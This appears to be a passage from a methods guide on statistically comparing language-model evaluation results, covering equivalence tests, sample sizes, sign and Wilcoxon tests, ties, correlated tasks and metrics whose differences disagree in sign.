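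- They use uncorrected values of d_z. Hedges' correction makes the values vary less and would lower the 77 to about 50.

In raw units, the variance across the six invented tasks is 4.84, of which seed noise accounts for about 2.97. A margin of 1 point would require about 42 tasks with five seeds, or about 23 with twenty seeds. A margin of 2 points would require about 11 tasks with five seeds. Doubling the margin cuts the number of tasks to a quarter, so the choice of margin affects the size of the evaluation more than almost anything else.

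Evaluators have to fix the number of tasks in advance or use a test that accounts for repeated checks. Patra and Jha simulated studies with no true effect in which researchers checked for significance up to 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05. In these simulations, 37.6% of the studies gave a false positive, instead of 5%. Adding tasks until the interval fits inside the margin would similarly produce too many false claims of equivalence.

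### Seeds and questions within a single task

For a claim about one task, precision depends on the number of seeds and questions, not on the number of tasks. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that detecting a difference with 90% power takes 11 seeds per method if the difference is 6.3 points and 40 if it is 3.2 points. Equivalence tests with those differences as margins would need almost the same numbers, 11 and 41. Showing that two training methods differ by less than 1 point would take about 420 seeds per method.

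All these seed counts depend on the standard deviation of 4.4 points, which comes from only three runs. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting a 6.3-point difference could take as few as 3 seeds or as many as 400. Three runs are enough to reveal a noise problem but far too few to plan a study. A team would do better to plan with the spread from earlier work on similar models.

Singh tabulates how many questions are needed to certify a compressed model. On each question, the difference between two models' scores is −1, 0 or +1. If the models are equally accurate, its variance equals the share of questions that only one of them gets right. In one of Singh's comparisons, two ways of compressing the same model, GPTQ and AWQ, scored within 0.58 points of each other on GSM8K, but only one of them was right on 17.7% of the questions. Singh calculates that certifying them as equivalent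 within 2 points would take 2,730 questions, but the evaluation had 1,000.

The tables understate the sample sizes needed. Singh adds 0.84 to 1.645, which gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of passing. But both tests have to pass, and the chance of that is only about 60% when the true difference is zero. Using 1.28 instead of 0.84 raises every sample size by 39%.

| Benchmark | Typical disagreement | Questions for ±2 points, from Singh | Questions for a true 80% chance |
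|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, which is enough to certify a typical compressed model by Singh's figure but not by the corrected one.

The correction also affects the one evaluation that Singh flagged in the audit, which comes from the paper that introduced GPTQ. It had 1,838 questions but needed 2,010. Singh considers the verdict uncertain because the requirement could be as low as 1,364 if the models disagreed less often than assumed. The correction raises that lower figure to about 1,890, so the evaluation would be slightly too small in either case. The other ten evaluations would still be large enough.

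Testing on enough questions can show only that two particular compressed models are equivalent. GPTQ and AWQ both use a random sample of text to decide how to compress a model, and Singh repeated each method with five different samples. In five of eight comparisons, which method scored higher depended on the sample. On MMLU, the choice of sample caused more variation than the choice of questions. Showing that the two methods are equivalent therefore requires repeated compression runs as well as enough questions.

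Singh also tested 1,707 published comparisons between compressed and original models. Among the newer ones, 17% passed an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points, 6% showed a significant difference, and 78% did neither. Many of these comparisons cover a single subject or subtask with few questions, so the high share of inconclusive results is not surprising.

### The Bayesian alternative

An equivalence test gives a pass or a fail, while a Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior to give the probability that the true mean lies within the margin. Bayesians call this margin the region of practical equivalence.

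With a prior that treats all values of the mean as equally plausible, the mean d in the invented example has a 54% probability of lying between −0.2 and +0.2. This is 1 minus the two p-values from the equivalence test, 0.18 and 0.28. Reporting this probability is more informative than saying only that the test failed, but 54% is not strong evidence of equivalence.

Other priors give very different answers. The table below uses normal priors centred on zero. The last column assumes that 77 tasks gave the same mean and standard deviation as the six. For simplicity, the calculations treat the standard error as known exactly, which makes the data look slightly more informative than they are.

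| Standard deviation of the prior | Probability within ±0.2 before the data | After 6 tasks | After 77 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 80% | 99.2% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 63% | 98.7% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 59% | 98.6% |

A paper that used the first prior could report a 97% probability that the effect is negligible, but that prior already put the probability at 95% before any data. With the widest prior, the data raise the probability from 16% to 59%, mainly by making very large effects unlikely. Patra and Jha say Bayesian probabilities are only as good as the model and prior behind them. With 77 tasks, the choice among these four priors hardly matters.

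The probability that the mean lies within the margin also depends on the prior for tau. If all values of the mean are equally plausible beforehand, the probability is 55% with tau fixed at zero and 45% with tau fixed at 0.5.

Earlier results can justify a narrow prior. If nearly all of thirty earlier comparisons of similar methods had produced mean effects within ±0.2, it would be reasonable to expect the next one to fall in that range too. A paper that uses such a prior should present those comparisons as part of its evidence.

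## Read the count of tasks won

Method A has the higher mean score on three of the six invented tasks. This even split and the mean d come from the same six differences, so the split is not independent evidence that the mean d is close to zero. Six tasks are also too few to say much about how often A would score higher on other tasks.

### Wins as coin tosses

If the methods were equally good, A would win each task with probability one half, like a coin landing heads. The sign test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Six tosses have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely sequences. One sequence has six heads and six sequences have exactly five, so A would win five or more tasks with probability 7/64. Doubling this to include the same splits in B's favour gives a two-sided p-value of 0.22.

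| Split of six tasks | Sequences at least this uneven | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3–3 | 64 of 64 | 1 |
| 4–2 | 44 of 64 | 0.69 |
| 5–1 | 14 of 64 | 0.22 |
| 6–0 | 2 of 64 | 0.031 |

Western Michigan University's *Lecture 9* gives a spreadsheet formula for the test. The formula doubles the probability of getting the smaller count or less. For an even split it returns 1.31, which a reader should treat as 1.

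With six tasks, the result is significant at the 5% level only if one side wins all six. With five tasks, even winning all five gives a p-value of 0.0625.

Although the p-value is 1, A's true win rate on similar tasks could be below one in five or above four in five. For three wins out of six, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.88. It contains every win rate at which "three or more wins" and "three or fewer wins" each have a probability of at least 2.5%. Wilson's interval is a little narrower, from 0.19 to 0.81.

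We can also judge the result by how probable it would be under different true win rates. If A wins each task with probability p, the probability of exactly three wins is 20 × p³ × (1 − p)³, because there are 20 ways to choose three tasks from six. This gives 0.31 for a win rate of 0.5 (no advantage), 0.19 for 0.7 and 0.08 for 0.8. An even split is only 1.7 times as probable under no advantage as under a win rate of 0.7. Someone who considered those two win rates equally likely beforehand should now give no advantage a probability of 63%.

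### How often a better method wins only half the tasks

Suppose A has a true d_z of 0.2 on every task, and the paired differences follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A's true lead is then 0.2s. The mean difference over five seeds has a standard error of s / √5, so the lead is 0.2 × √5, or 0.447 standard errors. A wins a task unless noise lowers the mean difference by more than this lead, so A has a 67% chance of winning each task.

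If the noise is independent across tasks, A wins exactly four of six with probability 0.329, five with probability 0.270 and all six with probability 0.093. These add up to 0.692, so A has a 31% chance of winning three or fewer. The table shows the same calculation for other effects.

| True d_z on every task | Chance of winning one task | Three or fewer wins of six | Six wins of six |
|---|---|---|---|
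| 0 | 50% | 66% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 31% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 3% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 0.1% | 80% |

Three wins are therefore reasonable evidence against a consistent "medium" advantage for A, but not against a small one. They are weaker evidence if the true effect varies between tasks. With a mean d_z of 0.2 and a tau of 0.5, A would win about 62% of tasks and would have a 42% chance of winning three or fewer.

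The win rate also depends on the number of seeds. With twenty seeds and a true d_z of 0.2, A would win 81% of tasks, and with enough seeds it would win nearly all of them, however small its lead. A high win rate therefore suggests that one method is consistently ahead but doesn't show by how much, and win rates from papers that used different numbers of seeds aren't comparable.

### What counting discards and what it protects against

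The count ignores the size of each lead, so A's lead of 0.2 points on Task 3 counts as much as B's lead of 4.2 points on Task 6. A's three leads add up to 3.1 points and B's to 6.8. The count also ignores how precisely each lead is measured. Even if A's true lead on Task 3 were exactly 0.2 points, five new seeds would put B ahead 41% of the time and change the count to 2–4.

*Reconstruction* (2026) tests whether language models can recover the idea of a research paper from the works it cites. A system of several models did better than the best single model on 343 papers and worse on 160. The study describes its sign test as a test of direction that does not measure the size of the gap.

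The size of a lead doesn't affect the count. Adding ten points to B's lead on Task 6 would greatly change the mean raw difference, but the count would still be 3–3. The count also works when tasks use different units. It is the same for raw differences, d_z and d_av, because dividing by a standard deviation never changes the sign of a task's difference, even though it can reverse the sign of the mean across tasks.

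In one published comparison, the mean favored one condition and the count of tasks won favored the other. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, studied AI agents that carry out long research and engineering tasks. Around the middle of a run, they let one copy of the agent continue with its accumulated experience and restarted another from the same partial solution with its memory and notes erased. They then compared the scores, from 0 to 1, of the next version each copy saved.

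Keeping the experience lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's score by an average of 0.0127 over 32 tasks, even though the score rose on 17 tasks and fell on only 10. Li and colleagues attribute the negative mean to a few runs in which the agent with experience saved an unfinished version and scored zero. A single drop from 0.6 to 0 would lower the mean by 0.019, which is more than enough to change its sign.

Whether the count or the average matters more depends on what the zeros mean. If the agent was about to finish the work, the count is a better guide to whether experience helps. If someone needs a working version at every step, the zeros are real failures and belong in the average. The count is not strong evidence either, because 27 flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 17–10 about 25% of the time.

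### Ranking the differences

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses more information than the sign test but less than a t-test. It ranks the tasks by the size of the difference between the two methods, ignoring its sign, then adds up the ranks of the tasks each method won. If the methods were equally good, each rank would be equally likely to go to either method.

| Task | Raw difference (points) | Rank | d_z | Rank |
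|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.8 | 4 | +0.90 | 6 |
| 2 | +1.1 | 3 | +0.55 | 4 |
| 3 | +0.2 | 1 | +0.10 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 2 | −0.15 | 2 |
| 5 | −2.0 | 5 | −0.40 | 3 |
| 6 | −4.2 | 6 | −0.70 | 5 |
| Rank sum for A | | 8 | | 11 |
| Rank sum for B | | 13 | | 10 |

For the raw differences, 22 of the 64 possible assignments give A a rank sum of 8 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 44/64, or 0.69. For d_z, the two rank sums are as close as possible, so the p-value is 1. The ranks slightly favour B when differences are measured in points and A when they are measured in d_z, so the choice of standardiser affects this test as well as the mean.

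Demšar (2006) makes the best-known argument for using ranks to compare methods over many datasets, in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. He raises three objections to the paired t-test. An average makes sense only if a difference of one point means the same thing on every dataset. With fewer than about 30 datasets, the test also needs normally distributed differences, and tests for normality are unlikely to detect non-normality in such small samples. An extreme difference on one dataset can also shift the mean and inflate the standard error.

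The Wilcoxon test relaxes the requirement that differences be comparable. It ranks them by size, so larger differences still count for more, but only their order matters. The test assumes that gains and losses of the same size would be equally likely if the methods were equally good, but it doesn't require a normal distribution.

Demšar also compared the tests using several learning algorithms and 1,000 random selections of 10 datasets from a collection of 40. The Wilcoxon test almost always gave lower p-values than the t-test, and the sign test was much weaker than either. The t-test should be more powerful when its assumptions hold, so Demšar concludes that those assumptions often fail in machine learning and recommends the Wilcoxon test unless there is good reason to trust them.

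A test that rejects more often is not necessarily right more often, and Demšar acknowledges that the experiment cannot identify the correct answer because the tests measure different kinds of difference. The recommendation also matters less for very small evaluations. With six tasks, both the Wilcoxon test and the sign test reach the 5% level only if one method wins all six. With seven, the Wilcoxon test can be significant despite one loss, if that loss is one of the two smallest differences.

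With more units to compare, researchers can use both tests and see whether accounting for the size of the differences changes the conclusion. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) compared two versions of a system that answers questions in many languages. It applied the sign test to the number of languages won and the Wilcoxon test to the sizes of the gains. After correction for multiple tests, the improvement for Llama-3.1-8B was significant on eight of ten datasets by the sign test and on nine by the Wilcoxon test.

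### Counting only significant wins

Some papers count a win only if it is statistically significant on that task, to exclude wins that could be due to chance. No task in the invented table would meet this standard, because with five seeds a paired t-test requires a d_z of at least 1.24 in either direction, and the largest value is 0.90.

Researchers who combine studies in medicine and psychology call this practice vote counting. Hedges and Olkin examined it in 1980, when reviewers commonly concluded that a treatment had an effect if a large share of studies showed a significant benefit. In a lecture on meta-analysis, Viechtbauer (2016) summarises their later result that, if the individual studies have low power, vote counting fails to find a true effect as the number of studies grows.

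Suppose a treatment works, but each study has only a 20% chance of a significant result. A reviewer who requires a majority of significant results would correctly conclude that the treatment works 6% of the time with five studies and about 0.04% of the time with 25. Adding studies makes the wrong conclusion almost certain, because the share of significant results approaches 20%, well below half.

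Counting directions does not have this flaw. If estimates are normally distributed, a study with a 20% chance of significance has about an 87% chance of estimating the right direction. Most of the estimates would then have the right direction 98% of the time with five such studies, and almost always with 25. With symmetric noise, a real advantage makes a win for the better model more likely than a loss, even if few results are significant.

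Vote counting can also make studies that agree appear to conflict. In an example from *Why vote-counting is bad*, three studies all estimate an effect between −0.3 and −0.4 standard deviations, but only one is significant. A reader who counts significant results would call the evidence inconsistent and become less confident after seeing the second and third studies, even though they support the first. In a more extreme example from Demšar, method A beats method B on all 1,000 datasets but never significantly, and nobody could reasonably attribute every win to luck.

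The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to medical reviews, draws the same distinction. In its chapter on alternatives to meta-analysis, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call vote counting based on significance "unacceptable", but they give a model sentence for reporting a count of directions. The sentence, reproduced in openMetaAnalysis' *Vote Counting with the Binomial Test and Wilson Confidence Interval Calculator*, reports that 10 of 12 studies favoured midwife-led care (83%, 95% interval 55% to 95%, p = 0.039). A language-model paper could report its wins in the same form.

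A count of tasks won is a poor substitute for the effect sizes. Bushman and Wang (2009), in *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, recommend using counts alone only if no study gives enough information to calculate an effect size. Researchers who compare language models have the score for every task, so they have little reason to publish only the count.

### Ties

Two methods can tie on a task because both answer every question correctly, the benchmark has few questions, or the scores are rounded. Rounding the invented differences to whole points would erase A's lead on Task 3 and change A's record from three wins and three losses to two wins, three losses and a tie.

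*Reconstruction* discards its 140 ties because they carry no information about direction, which leaves 503 papers. Demšar instead counts ties as evidence that the methods are equal, so gives half to each method and ignores one if the number is odd.

The treatment of ties can decide whether a result is significant. In Demšar's example, tuning one setting of a decision-tree algorithm improved results on ten datasets, worsened them on two, and left two tied. Discarding the ties gives ten wins out of twelve and a two-sided p-value of 0.039. Splitting them evenly gives eleven wins out of fourteen and a p-value of 0.057. Demšar calls the second result significant at the 5% level, but he relies on a table of critical values that is labelled two-tailed and fits a one-tailed test. The Wilcoxon test gives a clearly significant result on the same data, with rank sums of 93 and 12.

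Approximate thresholds can also be too lenient. *ECA-BLS* (2026), a neural network paper, splits ties evenly and requires 18 wins on 26 datasets for significance. The exact two-sided p-value for 18 wins is 0.076, so significance at the 5% level requires 19.

With six tasks, even one tie rules out a significant sign test, whether ties are dropped or split evenly between the methods (with one dropped if their number is odd). Five wins and a tie become five out of five under both rules, with a p-value of 0.0625. Four wins and two ties become four out of four (p = 0.125) if the ties are dropped, or five out of six (p = 0.22) if they are split. Authors should choose a rule before seeing the results and report wins, losses and ties separately. Many ties suggest that the methods often perform alike.

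### When the tasks share something

The coin-toss calculation requires independent tasks. It fails if the tasks share seed noise, for example from the same trained models.

Noise shared across tasks can have a large effect on the count. Suppose the methods are equally good, and the noise in each task's difference is the sum of a shared part and a separate part with the same normal distribution. A wins a task when the separate part is greater than the negative of the shared part. The six separate parts and the negative of the shared part are seven independent numbers from one distribution, so each is equally likely to be the smallest. A wins all six tasks when the negative of the shared part is the smallest, which has probability 1/7. One method or the other therefore wins all six 29% of the time, compared with 3% if the noise were independent across tasks. By the same reasoning, every count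 from zero to six is equally likely, so an even split happens 14% of the time instead of 31%.

*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* compared two ways of training a model to repair computer programs with deliberate errors. The new method had the higher average score in 11 of 12 cells, each of which combines one of four datasets with one of three types of error. If the cells were independent, the p-value would be 0.006. But the same six trained models, three per method, produced the scores in every cell, and two of the datasets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, reuse problems from the other two. If each dataset counted once, the p-value would be 0.125 even if the new method won on all four.

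The training runs are better evidence for the new method on this benchmark. The worst of the new method's three runs beat the best of the three standard runs on the score averaged over all twelve cells, and a test that treats each run as one observation gives a p-value of 0.004. The 11 wins also show that the advantage was not confined to one dataset or type of error.

Li and colleagues report more gains than losses from experience for all seven models. Seven independent wins out of seven would have a p-value of 0.016, but the models attempted the same 32 tasks, so some of the agreement may come from the choice of tasks.

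Such a test can give many false positives when observations share conditions. *Cell lines that share a well are not independent observations* (2026) examined a drug study that grew dozens of cell lines together in each well of a plate. The study had used a relative of the sign test that randomly flips the signs of the differences and treats every cell line as a separate observation. When the same test compared two wells that had received no drug, it found a significant difference on 5 of 13 plates, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

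Changing the unit of analysis can also drastically change language-model results. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) used a sign-flipping test on 13 models with three replicates each. Treating all 39 combinations as independent gave a p-value below 0.0001, while flipping the signs of all the models in a replicate together gave 0.25. Three replicates allow only eight patterns of signs, and because the test ignores the overall direction, 0.25 is the lowest p-value it could have produced, so this result does not show that there was no effect.

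The usual remedy is to combine results that share a source before counting. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), which compares two versions of a penalty used in training image classifiers, averages ten differences within each of eight cells. On one metric, this left one win, four losses and three ties, with a sign-test p-value of 0.375. According to the study, even eight overstates the number of independent observations, because the cells are four variants of each of two datasets.

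*Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks* (2026) applies its sign test to seven datasets and counts each once, even if it contains several tasks. It also splits its data into training and test sets in ten ways and reports how many splits favour each side. Because these splits share most of their training data, it presents that count as a measure of stability, not significance.

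## Compare metrics that disagree in sign

Suppose the invented evaluation also measured the share of answers in the required format, and method B came out slightly ahead. The summary would then list a mean d of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.60 for accuracy, and a mean d of −0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.49 for format. Chance alone often produces this pattern, so the opposite signs do not by themselves show a trade-off in which A answers better and B follows instructions better.

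### How often chance reverses a sign

If neither metric has a true effect and the two estimates are normally distributed with correlation r, their signs differ with probability arccos(r) / π.

| Correlation r | Chance that the signs differ |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 67% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 10% |

The formula comes from treating two estimates with correlation r as measurements of one random point in a plane, taken along two axes. The cosine of the angle between the axes is r. The signs differ when the point falls in either of two wedges, each as wide as that angle.

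Here r is the correlation between the errors of the two estimates over repetitions of the study. Two ways of grading the same answers will usually have a high r. Accuracy and cost can have a negative r, because a run with longer answers may be both more accurate and more expensive. When r is negative, reversals are more common than agreement, even when the methods are identical.

Comparing more metrics makes it more likely that some will disagree in sign. With four independent metrics and no true effects, all four signs agree one time in eight. If every pair of metrics has a correlation of 0.5, all four agree two times in five.

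Real effects make reversals rarer only if the effects are large compared with the noise. If A is truly ahead by one standard error on each of two independent metrics, the signs differ 27% of the time, falling to 4% if A is ahead by two standard errors on each. The invented mean of 0.05 is only 0.2 standard errors from zero. Even if the true mean were exactly 0.05, a new study of the same size would get a negative mean about 42% of the time.

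Opposite signs on two imprecise estimates are therefore weak evidence of a trade-off. Suppose A truly led by one standard error on accuracy and trailed by one on format, with independent errors. The observed signs would then appear 71% of the time, compared with 25% if there were no true difference on either metric. Someone who considered these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now give the trade-off a probability of 74%.

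### When a method trades one quality for another

Some sign disagreements would remain no matter how much data the researchers collected. For example, a model using method B might answer all 200 questions on a test and get 140 right. With method A, the model declines when it is unsure, so it answers 150 questions and gets 126 right. A's accuracy over all questions is 63%, seven points below B's 70%. But 84% of the answers given with A are correct, 14 points more than with B.

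The most common trade-off in language-model research is between accuracy and computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) tested several ways of using extra computation on 250 MMLU-Pro questions with Llama 3.1 8B. A debate among five copies of the model scored 56.7%, compared with 40.8% for a single greedy answer, but used about 17 times as many tokens.

A third option can show that neither of the compared methods is a good choice. Voting, which takes the most common of 16 independent answers, scored 58.1% and used 29% fewer tokens than the debate. The difference in accuracy between voting and debate was well within the noise, so there was no sign that the debate's extra tokens improved accuracy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's comparison of the debate with the single answer shows a real trade-off, but someone willing to use more tokens for higher accuracy would still have no reason to choose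 the debate over voting.

### When metrics reward different parts of the distribution

Two metrics can disagree because one measures how reliably a model solves a problem and the other measures whether it solves the problem at least once in several attempts. Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 problems on every attempt and never solves the other 40. A second model solves each of 80 problems on 30% of attempts and never solves the remaining 20. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 60 and the second solves 24 on average. With four attempts, the second has a slight lead, at 80 × (1 − 0.7⁴), or about 61. With ten, it solves about 78.

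Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. Their metric, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128.

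Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the curves crossed in the same direction on every mathematics benchmark and in every model family that Yue and colleagues tested. A stronger objection is that a model with many attempts may reach the right number by bad reasoning. To check this, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve, 25 for each model. The base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of its problems, and the trained model to 23.

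The reversal's implications for training are more controversial. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but does not give it new reasoning abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position for curriculum training, in which the problems follow a planned order. Yue and colleagues also studied models and training methods available by early 2025, so their evidence may not apply to later ones.

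Someone choosing between the models does not need to settle that debate. Pass@1 is the relevant metric for a user who needs one answer and cannot check it, while a programmer who can run every candidate against reliable tests may care more about pass@100.

Partial credit can cause a similar reversal. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of AI agents on cooperative tasks in an online role-playing game. On 100 tasks that a language model had adapted from human-written ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 26 and Gemini 3 Flash completed 24. But Gemini reached 61.3% of the tasks' checkpoints on average, compared with 49.1% for Claude. A completed task counts as 100%, so on the tasks it failed, Gemini must have reached about 49% of the checkpoints and Claude about 31%. Claude's lead of two completed tasks could easily be noise, so these results are not good evidence that Claude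 is better at finishing tasks.

The sign of a mean difference can also depend on the metric's scale. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined published results that compared multi-agent systems with single models. In one set of nine comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, the multi-agent systems were 1.7 percentage points less accurate on average, but they were slightly ahead, by 0.056, on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers).

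One model, GPT-5 nano, caused the reversal. Its accuracy rose from 5% to 35% (from one to seven of 20 problems), and log odds give large weight to changes near 0%. For the other eight models, the multi-agent systems did worse on both scales, by an average of about 5.6 percentage points and 0.18 in log odds.

### When the order of the runs and the mean disagree

One method can have the higher mean even if the other wins most comparisons between runs. Suppose method A scores 3.5 in four runs and 0 in the fifth, while method B scores 3 in all five. A's mean is 2.8 and B's is 3.0. But if we compare every run of A with every run of B, A wins 20 of the 25 pairs.

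Cliff's delta measures this ordering as the share of pairs A wins minus the share it loses, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Like the win count, it ignores the size of each lead.

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) reports both measures. The researchers gave coding agents short statements of values, let them improve a program over 15 sessions, and compared the results with those of agents told that they had no values. They ran each statement ten times on each of six tasks. On the task of finding formulas that fit scientific data, a statement about serving others had a delta of +0.36 over the control but a lower mean score (2.96 compared with 3.32).

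Neither figure is good evidence of a difference. The test of the means gave a p-value of 0.54. Assuming no ties, a delta of 0.36 with ten runs per group gives a p-value of about 0.19 on the usual rank test. Liang and colleagues call a delta above 0.43 large, but with so few runs, even a value just above that threshold would give a p-value of about 0.1.

The control group seems to have caused the reversal. All five statements had a positive delta on this task, including a placebo about scenery and the weather, which also had a slightly lower mean than the control. Most of the control runs were probably poor, while a few excellent ones raised the mean. The error figures fit this explanation, since the control's median error over the ten runs was 0.011 and its lowest was 0.00000001.

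If someone will run an agent once and use whatever it produces, delta helps show which option is more likely to give the better result. If they can run it ten times and keep the best program, the few excellent runs matter most, and neither delta nor the mean describes them well.

### When a score covers only successful runs

Researchers often measure cost, speed or efficiency only on the tasks a system completed. This can make a better system look worse, because it also completes harder tasks. Suppose system A solves five easy tasks with an efficiency of 0.75 on each and three hard tasks at 0.40, while system B solves only the five easy tasks, at 0.70. A is at least as good on every task, but its average efficiency on the tasks it solved is 0.62, below B's 0.70. If there are ten tasks and failures count as zero, A's average is 0.50 and B's is 0.35.

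Shu and colleagues' measure of collaboration ranks two models differently depending on whether failed tasks are included. It is the share of a team's actions that helped to complete the task, and failed tasks score zero. On the 100 human-written tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.320 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.294. On successful tasks alone, Gemini scored 0.609 and Claude scored 0.653.

The score over all tasks is the success rate multiplied by the average score on successful tasks. Claude completed 45% of the tasks, and 0.45 × 0.653 gives 0.294. Gemini completed 52%, which was enough to outweigh its lower score per success. Shu and colleagues interpret Claude's higher score per success as showing that it wastes fewer actions when it succeeds. That may be true, but Gemini's extra successes could also have come from tasks that required more trial and error. Comparing the two models on the tasks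 that both completed would help separate these explanations.

The gap of 0.044 on successful tasks is also small. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 across tasks, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.04. The choice of judge, the language model that decides which actions helped, adds further uncertainty. Over all tasks, using a different judge lowered Claude's score from 0.294 to 0.241, a shift twice the gap between Claude and Gemini, although the overall ranking stayed the same with all three judges that Shu and colleagues tried.

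### When averages use different weights

Suppose model A leads model B by 1 point on a benchmark with 900 questions and trails by 4 points on one with 100. Averaging over questions puts A ahead by 0.5 points, while averaging over benchmarks puts it behind by 1.5. The first average measures performance on the combined set of questions, and the second gives equal weight to the skill each benchmark tests.

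In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's synthesis, the weighting determines whether leaving out one study changes the sign. Five studies made 358 comparisons between multi-agent systems and a single greedy answer. Hangfan Zhang and colleagues contributed 180 of these, and their results were the least favourable to multi-agent systems.

| Weighting | All five studies (points) | Without Zhang and colleagues (points) |
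|---|---|---|
| Each comparison counts equally | −3.2 | −0.5 |
| Each study counts equally | −1.0 | +0.3 |

Excluding the study by Zhang and colleagues changes the average from −1.0 to +0.3 points, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty. The five study means are −5.8, −2.8, −0.7, 0.0 and +4.5 points. A t interval for their average runs from about −5.7 to +3.8, and without that study it runs from about −4.6 to +5.1. Both intervals include a substantial advantage in either direction, so the evidence about the average is inconclusive with or without the study.

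The choice of baseline matters more than the weights. A multi-agent system makes many calls to a model, so a fairer baseline lets the single model produce several answers too. When the single model could vote over several samples or had a matched budget, the average was negative under both weightings, with or without Zhang and colleagues. In Choi and colleagues' study, debate beat a single answer by 4.5 points but lost to a majority vote over five answers by 3.1. Six of the nine studies in the synthesis are sceptical audits, so it is not a random sample of the literature, but the reversal within Choi and colleagues' results does not depend on how the studies were chosen.

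### How to check a reversal

Before comparing signs, a reader should make sure that a higher value is better on every metric. For error rates, cost and response time, it is simplest to reverse the sign of the difference. Taking reciprocals instead can change which model does better on average. If model A takes 1 second on one task and 9 on another, while model B takes 4 on both, B has the lower average time. In tasks per second, A averages 0.56 and B averages 0.25, so A appears faster.

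Each metric then needs its own interval. The table below adds the format results to the invented example. The last column is the accuracy effect minus the format effect on each task.

| Task | d_z for accuracy | d_z for format | Accuracy minus format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.90 | +0.50 | +0.40 |
| 2 | +0.55 | −0.10 | +0.65 |
| 3 | +0.10 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| 4 | −0.15 | −0.80 | +0.65 |
| 5 | −0.40 | −0.50 | +0.10 |
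| 6 | −0.70 | 0.00 | −0.70 |
| Mean | +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| 95% interval | −0.58 to +0.68 | −0.61 to +0.41 | −0.41 to +0.71 |

On each metric, the data are compatible with a moderate advantage for either method. The interval in the last column also contains zero, so the data do not show that A's advantage depends on the metric. Showing a trade-off would require an accuracy interval entirely above zero and a format interval entirely below it. Excluding zero from the last column would not be enough, because A could be better on both metrics but by more on one.

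The effects on accuracy and format correlate at 0.53 across the six tasks. If the two means had the same correlation, chance would give them opposite signs about a third of the time. Six tasks are too few to estimate the correlation well, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9.

Resampling can estimate the joint uncertainty when the design is more complicated. The researcher draws tasks at random with replacement, draws seeds within each task, and calculates both metrics from the same draws. Repeating this thousands of times gives pairs of means, which show how often the two rise and fall together. Drawing separate samples for each metric would lose this information. For a claim about these six tasks only, the researcher would keep the tasks fixed and resample the seeds. If the same trained models produced the scores on every task, each draw should use the same seeds for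 all tasks.

Resampling raw differences is safer than resampling d_z. With five seeds, about one resample in 625 contains the same seed five times, which leaves d_z undefined. With only six tasks, the resampled intervals will still be too narrow.

### Several metrics, and one chosen in advance

With four independent metrics and no true effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of metrics, so each p-value must be below 0.0125. Holm's method controls the same risk but can detect more effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. With p-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200, one result is significant under Bonferroni and two are under Holm.

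A correction for multiple comparisons is needed to claim that A is better on at least one metric, but not to claim that A is better on one named metric and worse on another, because the second claim requires both tests to be significant.

The main table from Liang and colleagues compares five statements with the control on six tasks, and six of the 30 p-values are below 0.05. One of those six is for the placebo. After Holm's correction, the only result that would remain significant is that the statement about serving others did poorly on the game 2048. The strongest positive finding, that a statement encouraging bold changes improved scores overall, comes from a single test that combines all six tasks, with a p-value below 0.001.

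A simpler approach is to name a primary metric before seeing the data, test it at the usual 5% level, and treat the others as secondary. Researchers who don't do this can nearly always find something favourable to report. With four independent metrics and no true effects, A will look better on at least one of them 94% of the time.

Liang and colleagues name the score after the last session as their primary statistic and also report the average over all 15 sessions. The two metrics disagree in sign for the statement about serving others on a task about packing circles into a square. Its delta against the control was +0.56 (p = 0.03) by the final score and −0.08 by the average. Late improvements could explain the difference, but a reader who saw only one of the two figures would be misled.

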